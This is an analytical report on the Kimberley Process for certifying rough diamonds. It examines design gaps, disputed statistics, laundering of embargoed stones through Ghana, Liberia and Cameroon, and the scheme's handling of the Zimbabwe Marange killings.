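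The country had also made little effort at concealment, and had reported no production or imports that could explain its exports. If it had declared 5 million carats of local production, its figures would have balanced, like those of the tin mine with a spare quota, and reviewers would have needed an independent estimate of what its diggers could find to detect the false declaration. Large producers can hide foreign stones more easily. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared 8.9 million carats in 2025. An extra 5% would be about 450,000 carats, nine times the Republic of Congo's estimated output in 2004, and could be mistaken for the result of a good season.

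The removal also depended on a willing chair. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* noted at the time that Canada had chosen to send the mission and act on its findings, and that later chairs might be less aggressive.

Removing a country from the scheme did not close every market to it, because trade between two countries outside the scheme breaks none of its rules. In July 2005 Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs records of $156 million worth of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Participants had suspended Lebanon in 2004 for failing to pass the required law, and it was trying to rejoin.

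The Republic of Congo returned to the scheme in 2007. Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP* reports that the country had convinced experts its controls were tighter.

### Gaps in the design

A certificate has to name the country of origin only if all the stones in the parcel come from one country. Suppose a trader in Dubai imports three parcels, from Angola, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with a certificate that names its source. The trader sorts the stones by size and quality, as buyers prefer, and exports a new parcel with stones from all three countries. The UAE can issue a mixed-origin certificate for that parcel without naming the countries.

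The trade has moved from a custody model close to identity preservation, at the level of countries, to segregation, in which certified stones mix only with other certified stones. This is harmless if every certificate is reliable, but a later buyer who learns that one country's certificates were unreliable cannot tell which stones to avoid. Much of the world's trade passes through places where this mixing happens. The UAE issued 48% of all export certificates in 2025 and the EU another 24%, but the annual summary does not show how many were for mixed parcels.

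Certification also ends when someone polishes the stone. The rules cover diamonds that are "unworked or simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the first rough shaping). If a factory buys smuggled rough diamonds and polishes them, the finished stones can cross any border without a Kimberley certificate. People who buy diamond rings never see a certificate either, because it was issued for a parcel of rough stones that no longer exists.

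Jewellers rely instead on a system of warranties run by the World Diamond Council, the industry's main body, in which each seller gives the buyer a written assurance. The core document provides for independent auditors to check companies under this voluntary system, but does not oblige governments to require these audits. A government can therefore certify a dealer's exports without an outside audit of the dealer's books.

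Reviews are also confidential. A mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website, and participants and observers are supposed not to discuss compliance problems publicly. Confidentiality can persuade a nervous government to let reviewers in, but it also means that buyers may keep trusting a country's certificates after other governments have learned of serious weaknesses.

### Critics and a defender

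These gaps are central to a recent argument over whether the Kimberley Process should be a model for other minerals. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that it should not. It is a joint statement by the Belgian research group IPIS, the Canadian group IMPACT, the Congolese organisation CENADEP and the coalition of campaign groups that observes the scheme. Ahmed bin Sulayem has published a point-by-point defence. He chaired the scheme for the UAE and heads the Dubai free zone where much of the country's diamond trade takes place, so he has an interest in the scheme's reputation.

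IPIS and its partners think the scheme gives governments the wrong incentives. A government that wants buyers to trust its certificates has a strong incentive to play down problems in its own mines. Other governments have little reason to challenge it, since they will face reviews themselves. The groups say reviews have become rarer and shallower, with little follow-up. They prefer due diligence, a company's continuing duty to find, reduce and report risks among its suppliers, because it puts responsibility on the companies that trade the goods and allows for gradual improvement. They admit that due diligence has had uneven results.

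In *Indispensable integrity*, Bin Sulayem replies that the two approaches work together. State certification sets a legal minimum, and companies can add due diligence for labour abuses and other risks. He argues that voluntary company programmes cannot match the "sovereign accountability" of a scheme that makes governments answer for their exports. This is reasonable, because a customs officer can seize a parcel that lacks a certificate, while a company's due diligence policy does not bind a smuggler who never agreed to it.

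His answer on audits is weaker. He responds to the complaint that companies face no mandatory independent audits by pointing out that traders have to pass on written warranties and can lose their place on a diamond exchange for breaking the rules. In ISO's terms, a seller's warranty is a first-party statement. It makes sellers easier to punish once they are caught lying, but it does not help anyone catch them.

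Bin Sulayem also says consensus was needed to get 86 countries to accept the rules. His critics say it preserves the status quo. Both are probably right, and their main disagreement is over whether a stricter scheme could have attracted the same members. Christopher Vandome, a Chatham House researcher writing for Good Governance Africa, reports the view that few producing countries would have signed up if the definition of conflict diamonds had covered abuses by states. Under the narrower definition, the scheme has certified diamonds from governments accused of serious violence. Bin Sulayem calls this a limit of the scheme's political mandate and says the design is sound, but either way, buyers can't rely on certification to avoid such diamonds.

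The defence relies heavily on technology and better office procedures. In *Beyond consensus*, Bin Sulayem promotes a digital certificate platform called Verifico and notes that the UAE's Kimberley office is the only one certified to ISO 9001, a standard for managing an organisation's processes. Digital certificates should make forgery harder and confirmations faster, but neither improvement would have revealed the true source of the Republic of Congo's diamonds, which left the country with genuine certificates.

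He is more persuasive about valuation. Accurate valuation makes it harder to swap a parcel's stones for others of the same weight, and harder for exporters to cheat producing countries of tax. The 2025 statistics suggest that the gap between import and export prices in his own country, the UAE, is worth investigating. The UAE imported 91.2 million carats at an average of about $78 a carat and exported 89.6 million at about $104. Part of the difference may come from traders' margins, the value that sorting adds, or which stones traders kept in stock. Exporters elsewhere may also be declaring low prices on parcels bound for Dubai. The totals don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

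### The claim of "under 1%"

Bin Sulayem's main evidence of success is that conflict diamonds fell from an estimated 4–15% of the global market to under 1%. Researchers produce such figures by estimating how much rebel-held areas produce, putting a price on it and dividing by the value of world production, not by testing a sample of diamonds.

Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group later renamed IMPACT, explained the arithmetic behind its estimate in IDEX Online's *PAC Estimates Conflict Diamonds at 0.1%-0.2% of Trade* (2006).

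| Period | Estimated value of conflict diamonds | Share of world rough production |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s, low estimate | $400 million a year | 7% |
| Mid-1990s, high estimate | $800 million a year | 12–14% |
| 1999 | $255 million | 3.7% |
| 2005–06 | $9–23 million a year | 0.1–0.2% |

The 4% and the 15% are therefore mostly estimates for different years. The high figures come from a time when UNITA alone may have been exporting $700 million of diamonds a year. By 1999 it had lost many of its mines, and the group's estimate for Angola was down to $150 million. A later UN panel, still before the Kimberley Process started, thought UNITA "probably" sold 25–30% of the diamonds leaving Angola illegally, but said this could not be proved. JCK reports that these illegal exports amounted to about 5% of world supply, which would put UNITA's share of world supply at about 1.5% or less, not counting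 its stockpile. Much of the fall thus came before Kimberley certificates existed.

The rebels' share fell partly because the value of world rough diamond production rose, from $6.8 billion in 1999 to $12.7 billion in 2005. If rebels had earned the same $255 million in both years, their share would still have dropped from nearly 4% to 2%.

The figure for 2005–06 counts only Côte d'Ivoire, then the only country with officially recognised conflict diamonds. It leaves out violence by police, soldiers and criminal gangs, as well as ordinary smuggling. Global Witness reported in the same year that illicit trade of all kinds might be as much as 20% of the total. IPIS and its partners say that the scheme has recognised only two cases, Côte d'Ivoire and, from 2013 to 2024, the Central African Republic, and that hundreds of thousands of carats from these embargoed countries still reached the market.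 There has been no officially recognised case since 2024, so by the scheme's own definition the share would now be close to zero, whatever is happening at the mines.

Supporters sometimes quote a more impressive number, 99.8%, which Vandome describes as the share of conflict diamonds the scheme claims credit for stemming. The figure looks like a garbled version of one in the GAO audit, where 99.8% is the participants' share of world rough diamond production. That share doesn't measure how many of the participants' diamonds financed rebels.

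A small percentage of the world's rough diamonds can also pay for a war. One per cent of rough production in 2025 would be worth about $92 million. Sierra Leone's rebel diamonds were worth an estimated $70 million in 1999, near the end of a civil war that killed at least 50,000 people.

### Certification and the end of the wars

The fighting in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, and the wars in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended in 2003. The Angolan war ended soon after government soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, almost a year before the certification scheme officially started. When rebels disband or join a government, their diamonds stop being conflict diamonds, even if the same diggers sell to the same dealers. In 2006 Global Witness attributed the fall in conflict diamonds to peace agreements.

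The scheme might still have helped to prevent new fighting. Binzel and colleagues tested this by dividing Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. Using geology and the courses of rivers, they identified 689 squares where river diamonds are likely. They used likely deposits rather than actual mining sites because fighting may affect where people mine. Then, for each year from 1997 to 2013, they counted the squares with at least one battle.

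Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in diamond areas with the change elsewhere:

effect = (change in diamond squares) − (change in other squares)

For example, if the share of diamond squares with a battle fell from 9% to 4% while the share of other squares stayed at 4%, the estimated effect would be a fall of five percentage points. If the share of other squares had also fallen by two points, the estimated effect would be a fall of three points.

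Between 1997 and 2000, 8.6% of diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of other squares. Measured from 2001, the share of diamond squares with a battle fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to other squares in 2002 to 2005, more than half the earlier 8.6%. The relative fall was 6.5 to 7.2 points in the following two periods, partly because battles became more common in areas without diamonds.

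Binzel and colleagues tested whether their result simply reflected the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone by removing both countries. About half the effect for 2002–05 remained, though the evidence for it was statistically weak. For later years they found a clearer reduction of 4.0 to 4.5 points. They also compared squares within the same country and year, so that a peace that calmed a whole country equally would not affect the result, and estimated reductions of 4.5 points for 2002–05 and 3.7 for 2006–09. Areas suitable for mining gold, which the Kimberley Process does not cover, showed no similar fall.

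These checks rule out many alternative explanations, but peace rarely reduces violence equally across a country. If rebels had been fighting mainly over diamond fields, a peace agreement would reduce battles most in those fields, with or without certificates. The comparison with gold does not rule out this explanation, because the wars that ended were largely diamond wars. Removing Angola and Sierra Leone from the sample does not rule it out either, because Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo remained, and their wars ended at about the same time.

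Binzel and colleagues treat 2002 as the first year of the scheme because negotiators had asked countries that could issue certificates to start at once. That is a fair reading of the record, but the timing is also awkward because the two best-known diamond wars ended that same year.

Earlier findings were mixed. Binzel and colleagues cite a 2016 country-level study by Heffernan that found less conflict and a 2017 study by Berman and others that found no substantial effect. However, the 2017 study focused on industrial mines, while rebels relied mainly on river diggings.

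Trade research offers some support for the idea that certification made it harder for rebels to sell diamonds. Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that the scheme reduced international trade in rough diamonds from countries with ongoing internal conflicts. An effective barrier would reduce recorded trade, but so would smuggling, because stones that cross a border secretly disappear from one country's records and may turn up in another's.

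The scheme could also plausibly reduce fighting without tracing stones very well. Official exports from producing countries rose substantially after it began, and Sierra Leone's passed $140 million in 2005. Binzel and colleagues, drawing on research there by Nina Engwicht, suggest that a government may need only to keep rebels out of the legal market, by formal or informal means. If most producing countries manage that, a rebel group has few places to sell, even though officials cannot tell which pit a diamond came from. The effect would depend on governments wanting to cut off rebels' money and having enough control over their dealers to do it.

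## Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic: embargoed diamonds sold through neighbours

The Kimberley Process has officially treated stones from only two countries, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, as conflict diamonds. In both, rebels held mines and an embargo closed the legal market. Traders kept selling the stones through nearby countries, several of which belonged to the scheme and issued genuine certificates for them.

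### Rebel-held mines in Côte d'Ivoire

Civil war split Côte d'Ivoire in 2002, and a rebel alliance called the Forces nouvelles took the north, including the diamond fields around the towns of Séguéla and Tortiya. The government banned diamond mining that year. It also accepted exclusion from the Kimberley Process to limit the money reaching the rebels, according to Groupe de Recherche et de Plaidoyer sur les Industries Extractives and Partnership Africa Canada's *Tortiya, Losing Your Head over Diamonds* (2015). In December 2005 the UN Security Council required every country to keep out Ivorian rough diamonds. It lifted this embargo in April 2014.

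Mining continued anyway. In April 2006, UN investigators and Kimberley experts flew over the fields and then inspected several sites on the ground. The UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2006), which investigated breaches of the sanctions, reported that rebel soldiers controlled all the work at a large pit near the village of Bobi. At least 50 of them camped beside it. The rebels' leaders said they did not benefit directly from diamonds, but a year later the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2007) learned at the mines that the rebels took 8% of sales.

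The 2006 mission estimated output by measuring the pits and riverbeds, then multiplying by a guess at the diamond content and by the share that diggers recover. The result was 115,000 to 214,000 carats a year, worth $9–23 million at pre-war prices of $80 to $110 a carat. Partnership Africa Canada used the same range to estimate conflict diamonds' share of the trade.

Actual output may have been much higher than the 2006 estimate. In 2009 Kimberley experts raised their estimate to between 146,000 and 292,000 carats, while Côte d'Ivoire's state mining company put output at a million. The UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2011) thought the Kimberley estimate was probably too low, because it relied on pre-war yields from river gravel, and diggers had since moved to richer rock. At the earlier prices, a million carats would fetch $80–110 million. That is less than 1% of the value of world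 production in 2005, but an 8% levy would bring in $6–9 million a year, compared with $0.7–1.9 million on the 2006 estimate.

### Ghana's certificates

To sell these stones in the main markets, dealers needed a certificate from a country that could plausibly have mined them. Ghana had its own diamond fields and joined the Kimberley Process in 2003. Leading dealers in Ivorian stones moved there after the war broke out, including two Belgian brokers who became the biggest exporters of "Ghanaian" diamonds.

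| Ghana's exports | Carats | Value | Average per carat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 626,840 | $10.6 million | $17 |
| 2002 | 969,120 | $20.2 million | $21 |
| 2005 | 1,013,616 | $33.9 million | $33 |

The UN experts found the growth suspicious because Ghana had discovered no new deposits and its state-owned mine was running out. However, most of the increase in weight came before Ivorian dealers needed to sell through Ghana. The price is better evidence, because the average value per carat rose by 60% between 2002 and 2005 while the weight rose by less than 5%. Ivorian stones are similar in size to Ghana's but of higher quality, so mixing them in would have raised the average value. Rising world prices may also have contributed.

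Ghana's state diamond-marketing company gave another explanation, saying that diamonds once smuggled into Côte d'Ivoire now stayed in Ghana and that open competition among buyers had improved prices. It admitted that it could not prove its supply chain was clean.

Traders could easily get a Ghanaian certificate for an Ivorian stone. Ghana's system relied on a receipt that was supposed to record where a digger found a stone and what it looked like, but the UN experts found neither detail in the receipt books. Sellers later in the chain filled in purchase vouchers that had no space for the original receipt number, so officials could not trace a parcel back to a mine. A trader could present Ivorian stones with Ghanaian vouchers, and the export office would issue a genuine certificate.

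Ghana's statistics could not expose the fraud either. The country had no geological estimate of what its diggers could produce, and it appeared to derive its production figures from its exports. Fraud in the Republic of Congo was detected because exports far exceeded production, but the same comparison would never have shown a discrepancy in Ghana.

The state company's valuers did notice some foreign stones. They had reported five suspicious shipments since 2003, but the company returned all five to their owners without investigating or telling anyone.

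Participants discussed the case at their annual meeting in Botswana in November 2006. Amnesty International and other campaign groups had asked that Ghana stop all exports until it had adequate controls, or face suspension. Governments chose a milder course. The Kimberley Process' *Final Communiqué* (2006) required Ghana to take immediate steps to ensure that it exported only its own diamonds, with a review mission to visit in three months. If Ghana failed, it could lose its place in the scheme.

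A plan led by the European Commission then called for Ghana to register its informal diggers, strengthen its internal controls and estimate how much it could produce. The review mission of March 2007 found strong controls at the point of export, but unregistered diggers still mined more than 75% of the country's diamonds. Early the next year, officials told the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2008) that they had made no progress on registration. By 2010 Ghana had registered 6,420 of an estimated 10,000 diggers. It stayed in the scheme, although its paper trail still had the same gap.

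### Liberia, Guinea and Mali

From 2007 the traders shifted to Liberia, which joined the Kimberley Process that year. Liberia's paperwork was better than Ghana's. Each dealer's receipt carried the number of the original mining voucher, so an official could trace a parcel back to the miner who first reported it. But the voucher recorded only where that miner claimed to have found the stones. UN experts found stones registered as coming from Camp Alpha, in Liberia, that matched Ivorian production in shape, colour, size and clarity. They concluded that nine countries had received diamonds with fraudulently obtained Liberian certificates.

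Guinea's exports tripled between 2007 and 2008, although it had reported no new deposits. Its officials admitted they could not police the border or the mines. They later reported new diamond fields near Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia. These might explain part of the increase, but nobody had yet established what stones from those fields looked like. According to National Jeweler's *Ivory Coast officer violating embargo*, the main buyer of Ivorian diamonds eventually told UN experts that he sent stones to Guinea and Liberia for certificates.

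Mali was a different kind of outlet. It did not belong to the scheme and could not issue certificates, so diamonds sold there bypassed the scheme rather than entering it under false pretences. Malian buyers dealt in large or high-quality stones, which are worth the trouble of smuggling. When UN experts raised the smuggling at the Botswana meeting, participants could not act against Mali because it was outside the scheme, according to a follow-up report by the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2006).

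### How few shipments officials stopped

Campaign groups including IPIS say the Kimberley Process stopped "only a handful of shipments" from the two embargoed countries. The UN reports on Côte d'Ivoire support this.

| Date | Place | What officials held | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Dubai | A parcel with a Ghanaian certificate | Released in September 2006 |
| November 2006 | Dubai | Another parcel with a Ghanaian certificate | Released in January 2007 |
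| 2007 | Israel | One 14-carat stone from Mali, worth about $71,600 | Experts judged it Ivorian |
| December 2007 | Bamako airport, Mali | 31 stones | Seized; UN experts asked for tests of origin |
| 2008 | Czech Republic | Two stones | Confiscated, and two people fined |

The first Dubai case shows how hard it was to prove where a stone came from. The first examination concluded that the diamonds were probably South American, despite their certificate. A second examination noted that some stones from Ghana, Tortiya and Guyana closely resemble one another, and Dubai released the parcel to the importer. The UN experts thought it should have gone to judicial investigators. In the second case, Dubai asked the diamond industry for an opinion on the stones' origin but released them before the UN experts had seen any answer.

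Most parcels were not examined this way. In 2006 the UN experts compared import controls in Belgium, Israel and the UAE. All three opened parcels at random, but none checked where the diamonds came from, and a valuer's suspicions had never led to a judicial investigation.

Police investigators in Antwerp achieved more by following the people and payments behind the trade. They found that Ivorian diamonds had reached the city through Ghana, and that buyers had paid millions of dollars for them outside the official banking channel that Ghana had presented as a safeguard. A Belgian prosecutor indicted the importing company.

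### The Central African Republic and the Cameroon route

In 2003, the Kimberley Process's first year, François Bozizé captured Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, and became president. His rebel forces had exploited diamonds, but Beevor (2024) explains in *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* that those diamonds no longer met the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds because he now led the government instead of a rebel movement. The scheme suspended the country for two months and then readmitted it.

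The Séléka coalition overthrew Bozizé in March 2013, and this time the suspension lasted. The scheme temporarily suspended exports that May, but some shipments still went abroad, and it imposed a full suspension in June 2014. Séléka commanders took over gold and diamond towns. One seized a diamond-buying house in the south-west, where he reportedly made miners sell him stones for a fraction of their value and pay him for permits to dig. Anti-balaka militias later helped drive Séléka's forces north. Armed groups on both sides profited from the mines, often by taxing people travelling in and out.

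The south-west gradually came back under government control. The Kimberley Process allowed five districts there to export again from July 2015 and three more from September 2016. The rest of the country stayed under embargo until November 2024.

Diamonds kept leaving the Central African Republic throughout the ban. A UN panel estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since it began (Max, 2015, *UN Panel Says Illegal Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict*). That is less than half of the 366,000 carats the country exported legally in 2012 alone. Fighting may have cut production, and traders may have been holding stones back, but a panel working in a war zone could also have missed much of the trade.

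Later figures suggest more smuggling. LandLinks, a US government-backed website on land and resource rights, cites a US Geological Survey estimate that miners produced 330,000 carats in 2017, half of them in five districts already cleared to export. Legal exports in 2018 were 11,526 carats. If production was similar in both years, smugglers handled well over 90% of production.

Much of this trade went through Cameroon, a Kimberley participant. *Cameroon involved in Central Africa blood diamond trade* (Charbanneau, 2015) reported the UN panel's finding that trafficking into Cameroon was helping to finance the war. Partnership Africa Canada traced the route in *From Conflict to Illicit*, in which a diamond buyer in the Cameroonian town of Batouri called traceability between the two countries "a joke". *Cameroon involved in Central African ‘conflict diamonds’ trade* reported that the group blamed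 poor controls, smuggling and corruption for letting the stones into Cameroon's legal supply chain.

The location of the mines made smuggling easier. Legal exporters had to sell through a government office in Bangui, the capital. A former member of the UN panel told Beevor that many of the richest mining areas are minutes from a border but hours or even days from Bangui.

### Why a neighbour's controls fail

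To certify only its own diamonds, a government has to know who digs them, which is hard when thousands of artisanal miners sell to any available trader. Ghana had one office for recording production, and some mines were up to 200 kilometres away. Carriers often took the stones there for the miners, so foreign diamonds could be added to a parcel before any official saw it.

Where officials have no independent estimate of local production, as in Ghana, they have to judge a diamond's origin from the stone itself. By 2006 the Kimberley experts had begun a "footprint" for Côte d'Ivoire, a profile of the diamonds typical of its fields, which made Ivorian stones easier to recognise in Liberian parcels. Guinea had no footprint, and its officials lacked the expertise to tell Guinean diamonds from Ivorian ones.

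The embargo creates a reason to smuggle. A stone that nobody can legally export from the Central African Republic becomes more valuable once it has Cameroonian papers, and the difference in price can pay a carrier, a dealer and a corrupt official. Traders can profit from smuggling even without an embargo if the neighbour has lower taxes, better prices or a buyer closer to the mine.

A neighbouring country gains little by inspecting diamonds closely. Ghana's state company marketed diamonds, licensed buyers and inspected parcels. If it rejected suspicious stones, it risked losing business and admitting that earlier certificates might be false. The Kimberley Process also took eight months to give the UN experts access to its trade statistics, which kept them from completing their investigation.

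### Did the embargo strengthen the black market?

The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Without real, transformative change, KP reform cycle risks joining long list* argues that the embargo on the Central African Republic "fueled a vast black market" that financed crime and rebellion. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, based on interviews with miners, traders, officials and others, reaches a similar conclusion and finds that the embargo often hurt artisanal miners more than armed groups.

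Smuggling was already common in the Central African Republic before 2013. *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (Verbruggen, 2022) cites expert estimates, including the World Bank's, that 25–40% of the country's diamonds left illegally. Legal exports in 2012 were 366,000 carats, so smugglers would have taken between 122,000 and 244,000 carats that year. The figures for 2017 and 2018 imply about 318,000 carats. These rough numbers suggest that the black market grew by between 30% and 160%, even though total production fell.

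Some of that growth was automatic, because an embargo turns every export from a closed district into smuggling. But this does not explain why legal exports were so low after some districts reopened. Miners in five of them produced about 164,000 carats in 2017, yet the whole country legally exported only 7% of that amount the following year. Smuggling networks may have become established during the ban and kept their customers afterwards. The extra checks on exports from reopened districts also made the legal route more complicated.

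But Verbruggen notes that the country also lost its trading link with Antwerp in 2016, and that official exports rose from 2020, when a new buying house arrived. They reached 118,000 carats in 2022, while most mining zones were still under embargo. Having a legal buyer seems to have mattered a great deal.

Venezuela's diamonds were also sold through a neighbour, although they were not under embargo. Venezuela belonged to the Kimberley Process but from 2005 habitually failed to issue certificates, apparently because of corruption and a weakening state. According to Beevor, smugglers took a very large share of its diamonds to Guyana and sold them there. Participants called for a review mission in 2006 but did not suspend Venezuela, because no rebels were involved. It withdrew voluntarily in 2008. An embargo can worsen smuggling, but so can a government's failure to provide a working legal channel.

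The ban was costly for the Central African Republic. Diamonds had provided about half of its exports and a fifth of its budget receipts in 2012, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. The country's mines minister said the ban was "adding misery to misery".

The embargo could hurt miners more than the rebels who taxed them. For example, if a stone would fetch $170 a carat legally but only $120 from a smuggler, an armed group taking 8% of the sale would lose $4 a carat, while the diggers and traders would lose $46. Armed groups could also turn to gold, which the embargo did not cover. IPIS found that many miners moved to gold from 2016, mainly because diamond prices fell and the economy worsened, and that gold became a significant source of money for armed groups.

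There was still a good case for imposing the ban. Before 2013, armed groups in the north-east had profited from diamonds for years while Bozizé's government denied the problem and exported stones from the whole country without restriction. If the scheme had allowed such exports under Séléka, it would have certified diamonds that its members knew were funding a war. Global Witness' *A Game of Stones* reports that both sides used diamond wealth to fund their violence. The ban also gave the government a reason to secure mining districts, since legal exports could resume one district at a time. A lower price also reduces rebels' income if they can't dig or tax more stones to make up for it, but the estimates of smuggled carats do not show how large that reduction was.

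This case was weaker by 2024, at least in districts that the government controlled and where diggers bore most of the cost. It was less clear elsewhere. The UN Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic (2023) found that armed groups still disrupted areas the government wanted to reopen, though not systematically, and that government forces were taking illicit payments there.

The Kimberley Process cited improved conditions when it lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024. IPIS attributes the decision largely to political pressure and says participants had no clear strategy for dealing with corruption, insecurity and smuggling. The Civil Society Coalition had told participants to lift the embargo if they could offer nothing better, but warned that this alone would not make mining communities safer or richer.

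## Zimbabwe: diamonds certified despite abuses by a member government

In Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, rebels had seized diamond fields, so the Kimberley Process had clear authority to act. In Zimbabwe, a participant in the scheme, the government's own police and soldiers killed miners. Participants argued about the case for three years and then allowed Zimbabwe to export the diamonds.

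### The killings in Marange

In June 2006 a diamond rush began in Marange, a poor district in eastern Zimbabwe near the border with Mozambique. President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, encouraged it by declaring the fields open to anyone. That November the police took control of them. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009) reports that officers killed, tortured and beat miners while illegal mining and trading continued.

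On 27 October 2008 the army launched Operation Hakudzokwi ("No Return"). Over three weeks, soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages, killing more than 200. Between 1 and 12 November, the morgue in the nearby city of Mutare received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds. Soldiers then forced miners, including children, to dig for them. Human Rights Watch found that the army rotated its brigades through the fields so that important units could profit. Zimbabwe was close to bankruptcy, and ZANU-PF needed the soldiers' loyalty.

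The mines minister, Obert Mpofu, denied that the security forces had killed anyone. He told parliament in March 2009 that, according to the police, illegal diggers had murdered one another in fights over pits and stones.

### Why the case turned on smuggling

Zimbabwe had no civil war or rebel army, so Human Rights Watch conceded that Marange's stones were not, strictly speaking, conflict diamonds. It argued for a broader reading because the preamble to the scheme's core document mentions "systematic and gross human rights violations". But the preamble refers to violations committed during conflicts, and every participant, including Zimbabwe, must consent to any change to the document.

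The rules did require Zimbabwe to control its diamonds, so smuggling gave the scheme a reason to act. A review mission visited from 30 June to 4 July 2009, and its interim report condemned "unacceptable and horrific violence against civilians by authorities", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Watchdog slams abuse at Zim diamond mines* (2009).

Golan (2009) reports in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* that the mission's members also watched soldiers use civilians to mine illegally and saw three army personnel overseeing diggers as they washed gravel. Trade statistics showed a gap of 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 in 2008, equal to 30% and 59% of Zimbabwe's production. The reviewers concluded that government bodies were taking part in the smuggling, so the scheme should hold the state responsible. They asked Zimbabwe to suspend itself, and asked participants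 to consider suspending it for at least six months.

Treating Marange as a smuggling problem made tighter control the remedy, and soldiers who keep unlicensed diggers off a diamond field can be presented as providing that control. Zimbabwe could have met the scheme's requirements by stopping the smuggling, without holding anyone responsible for the killings.

After visiting Zimbabwe in March 2009, Bernhard Esau of Namibia, who chaired the scheme that year, said suspension would "only help exacerbate the problems" there and would not keep Marange stones out of the legal trade. The later smuggling from the Central African Republic suggests that his second point was reasonable. Human Rights Watch replied that the scheme had been engaging with Zimbabwe since 2006 while the abuses got worse, and that without the threat of suspension the government had little reason to change.

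### The work plan and the monitor

Kimberley Process participants met in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. In their *Administrative Decision*, they agreed that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance" but did not suspend Zimbabwe. Instead, they adopted a work plan that, according to Human Rights Watch, Zimbabwe had proposed.

The plan's main restriction was that no diamonds could leave Marange until a Kimberley monitor had examined and certified them. The choice of monitor required Zimbabwe's consent. The government also promised to license small-scale miners, tighten the border with Mozambique and have an independent auditor account for stockpiled stones. Soldiers would withdraw in phases as investors moved in and set up their own security, but the plan set no deadline. None of its twelve items required an investigation of the killings, although the review mission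 had recommended appointing a human rights expert.

The monitor, Abbey Chikane, reported in June 2010 that Zimbabwe "has satisfied minimum requirements" and should be allowed to export. He wanted the army to leave gradually because illegal diggers might return if it left at once. IRIN's *The Blood Diamond is Making a Comeback* (2010) contrasts his report with one by Global Witness, which called for Zimbabwe's suspension and linked the new mining companies to ZANU-PF and the military elite.

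The disagreement was partly about the standard, since the minimum requirements were mainly about controlling the trade. But campaigners also disputed the facts. Global Witness said Zimbabwe had made almost no progress on key parts of the plan, including smuggling.

### How consensus works as a veto

Because the scheme decides by consensus and a government under review keeps its say, Zimbabwe could block its own suspension. Taking away that right might not have been enough. Franziska Bieri, an academic who has written a book on the scheme, said that "one country is always willing to veto for another country" that is an ally or needs a favour. She was speaking to Chadwick and Cornish (2018), in *Can the EU revive a troubled scheme against conflict diamonds?*

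A veto favours whatever arrangement is already in force. In 2009 Zimbabwe was a full participant, so it could be suspended only if everyone agreed. Once the work plan restricted exports from Marange, the veto helped governments that opposed those exports. In June 2010 a meeting in Tel Aviv ended without a decision on whether exports could resume, which the civil society coalition called the "least bad" outcome.

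That July, participants agreed to allow two supervised exports by September, and later exports would depend on a further review, according to Indian Jeweller. In November, Chikane certified more Marange stones although the restrictions were still in place. Global Witness (2010) urged the industry to tell its members not to buy "improperly certified" diamonds.

In March 2011 the next chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tried to settle the matter himself by telling Zimbabwe it could export immediately. Rukuni (2011) reported in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* that the United States threatened to act against buyers because the state mining company involved was under American sanctions.

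After another inconclusive meeting that June, Yamba announced that two Marange mines could export. Most participants supported his text, but the United States, Canada and the EU objected. JCK reported that almost everyone agreed in principle that the two mines should export. They disagreed over safeguards, such as protecting local groups that monitored the area. Human Rights Watch (2011) complained that Yamba's decision allowed exports "without any monitoring for human rights abuses". Campaign groups walked out and later boycotted the annual meeting in Kinshasa. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011), Yamba replied that he would "continue to work with those who wish so".

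In Kinshasa that November, participants reached consensus on a text proposed by the EU. It allowed two companies, Marange Resources and Mbada, to export at once, and others to follow after checks. A third company, Anjin, passed the checks on 17 November, according to the Kimberley Process' *Zimbabwe Annual Report 2011*. The World Diamond Council, an industry group, called the agreement "a real milestone" that would let Zimbabwe benefit from its resources.

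In a statement published by Global Witness, the civil society coalition said participants had thrown away their main leverage. Exports no longer meaningfully depended on the work plan, and the army was still deeply involved in mining. Local groups kept their access to the fields but lost their official status as monitors, which had promised some protection to activists who had faced arrest and harassment.

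Eli Izhakoff, the Council's president, had suggested in 2010 that a majority of two-thirds or 75% could replace consensus. This would have stopped Zimbabwe from blocking a decision alone, but it might also have allowed the Marange exports sooner, since most governments supported Yamba's text. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness worried that simple majority rule could leave civil society "without a voice", and suggested using it only for particular questions, such as non-compliance. Campaign groups had no vote, so they depended on at least one sympathetic government being able to block a decision.

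### Why Global Witness and IMPACT left

Global Witness, which had helped create the Kimberley Process, left soon after the Kinshasa decision. It said the scheme had failed three tests: Ivorian conflict diamonds, Venezuela's rule-breaking and the violence in Zimbabwe. The group called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering" because certificates let dirty stones mix with clean ones. It wanted laws requiring companies to investigate their supply chains, with independent audits and public reports.

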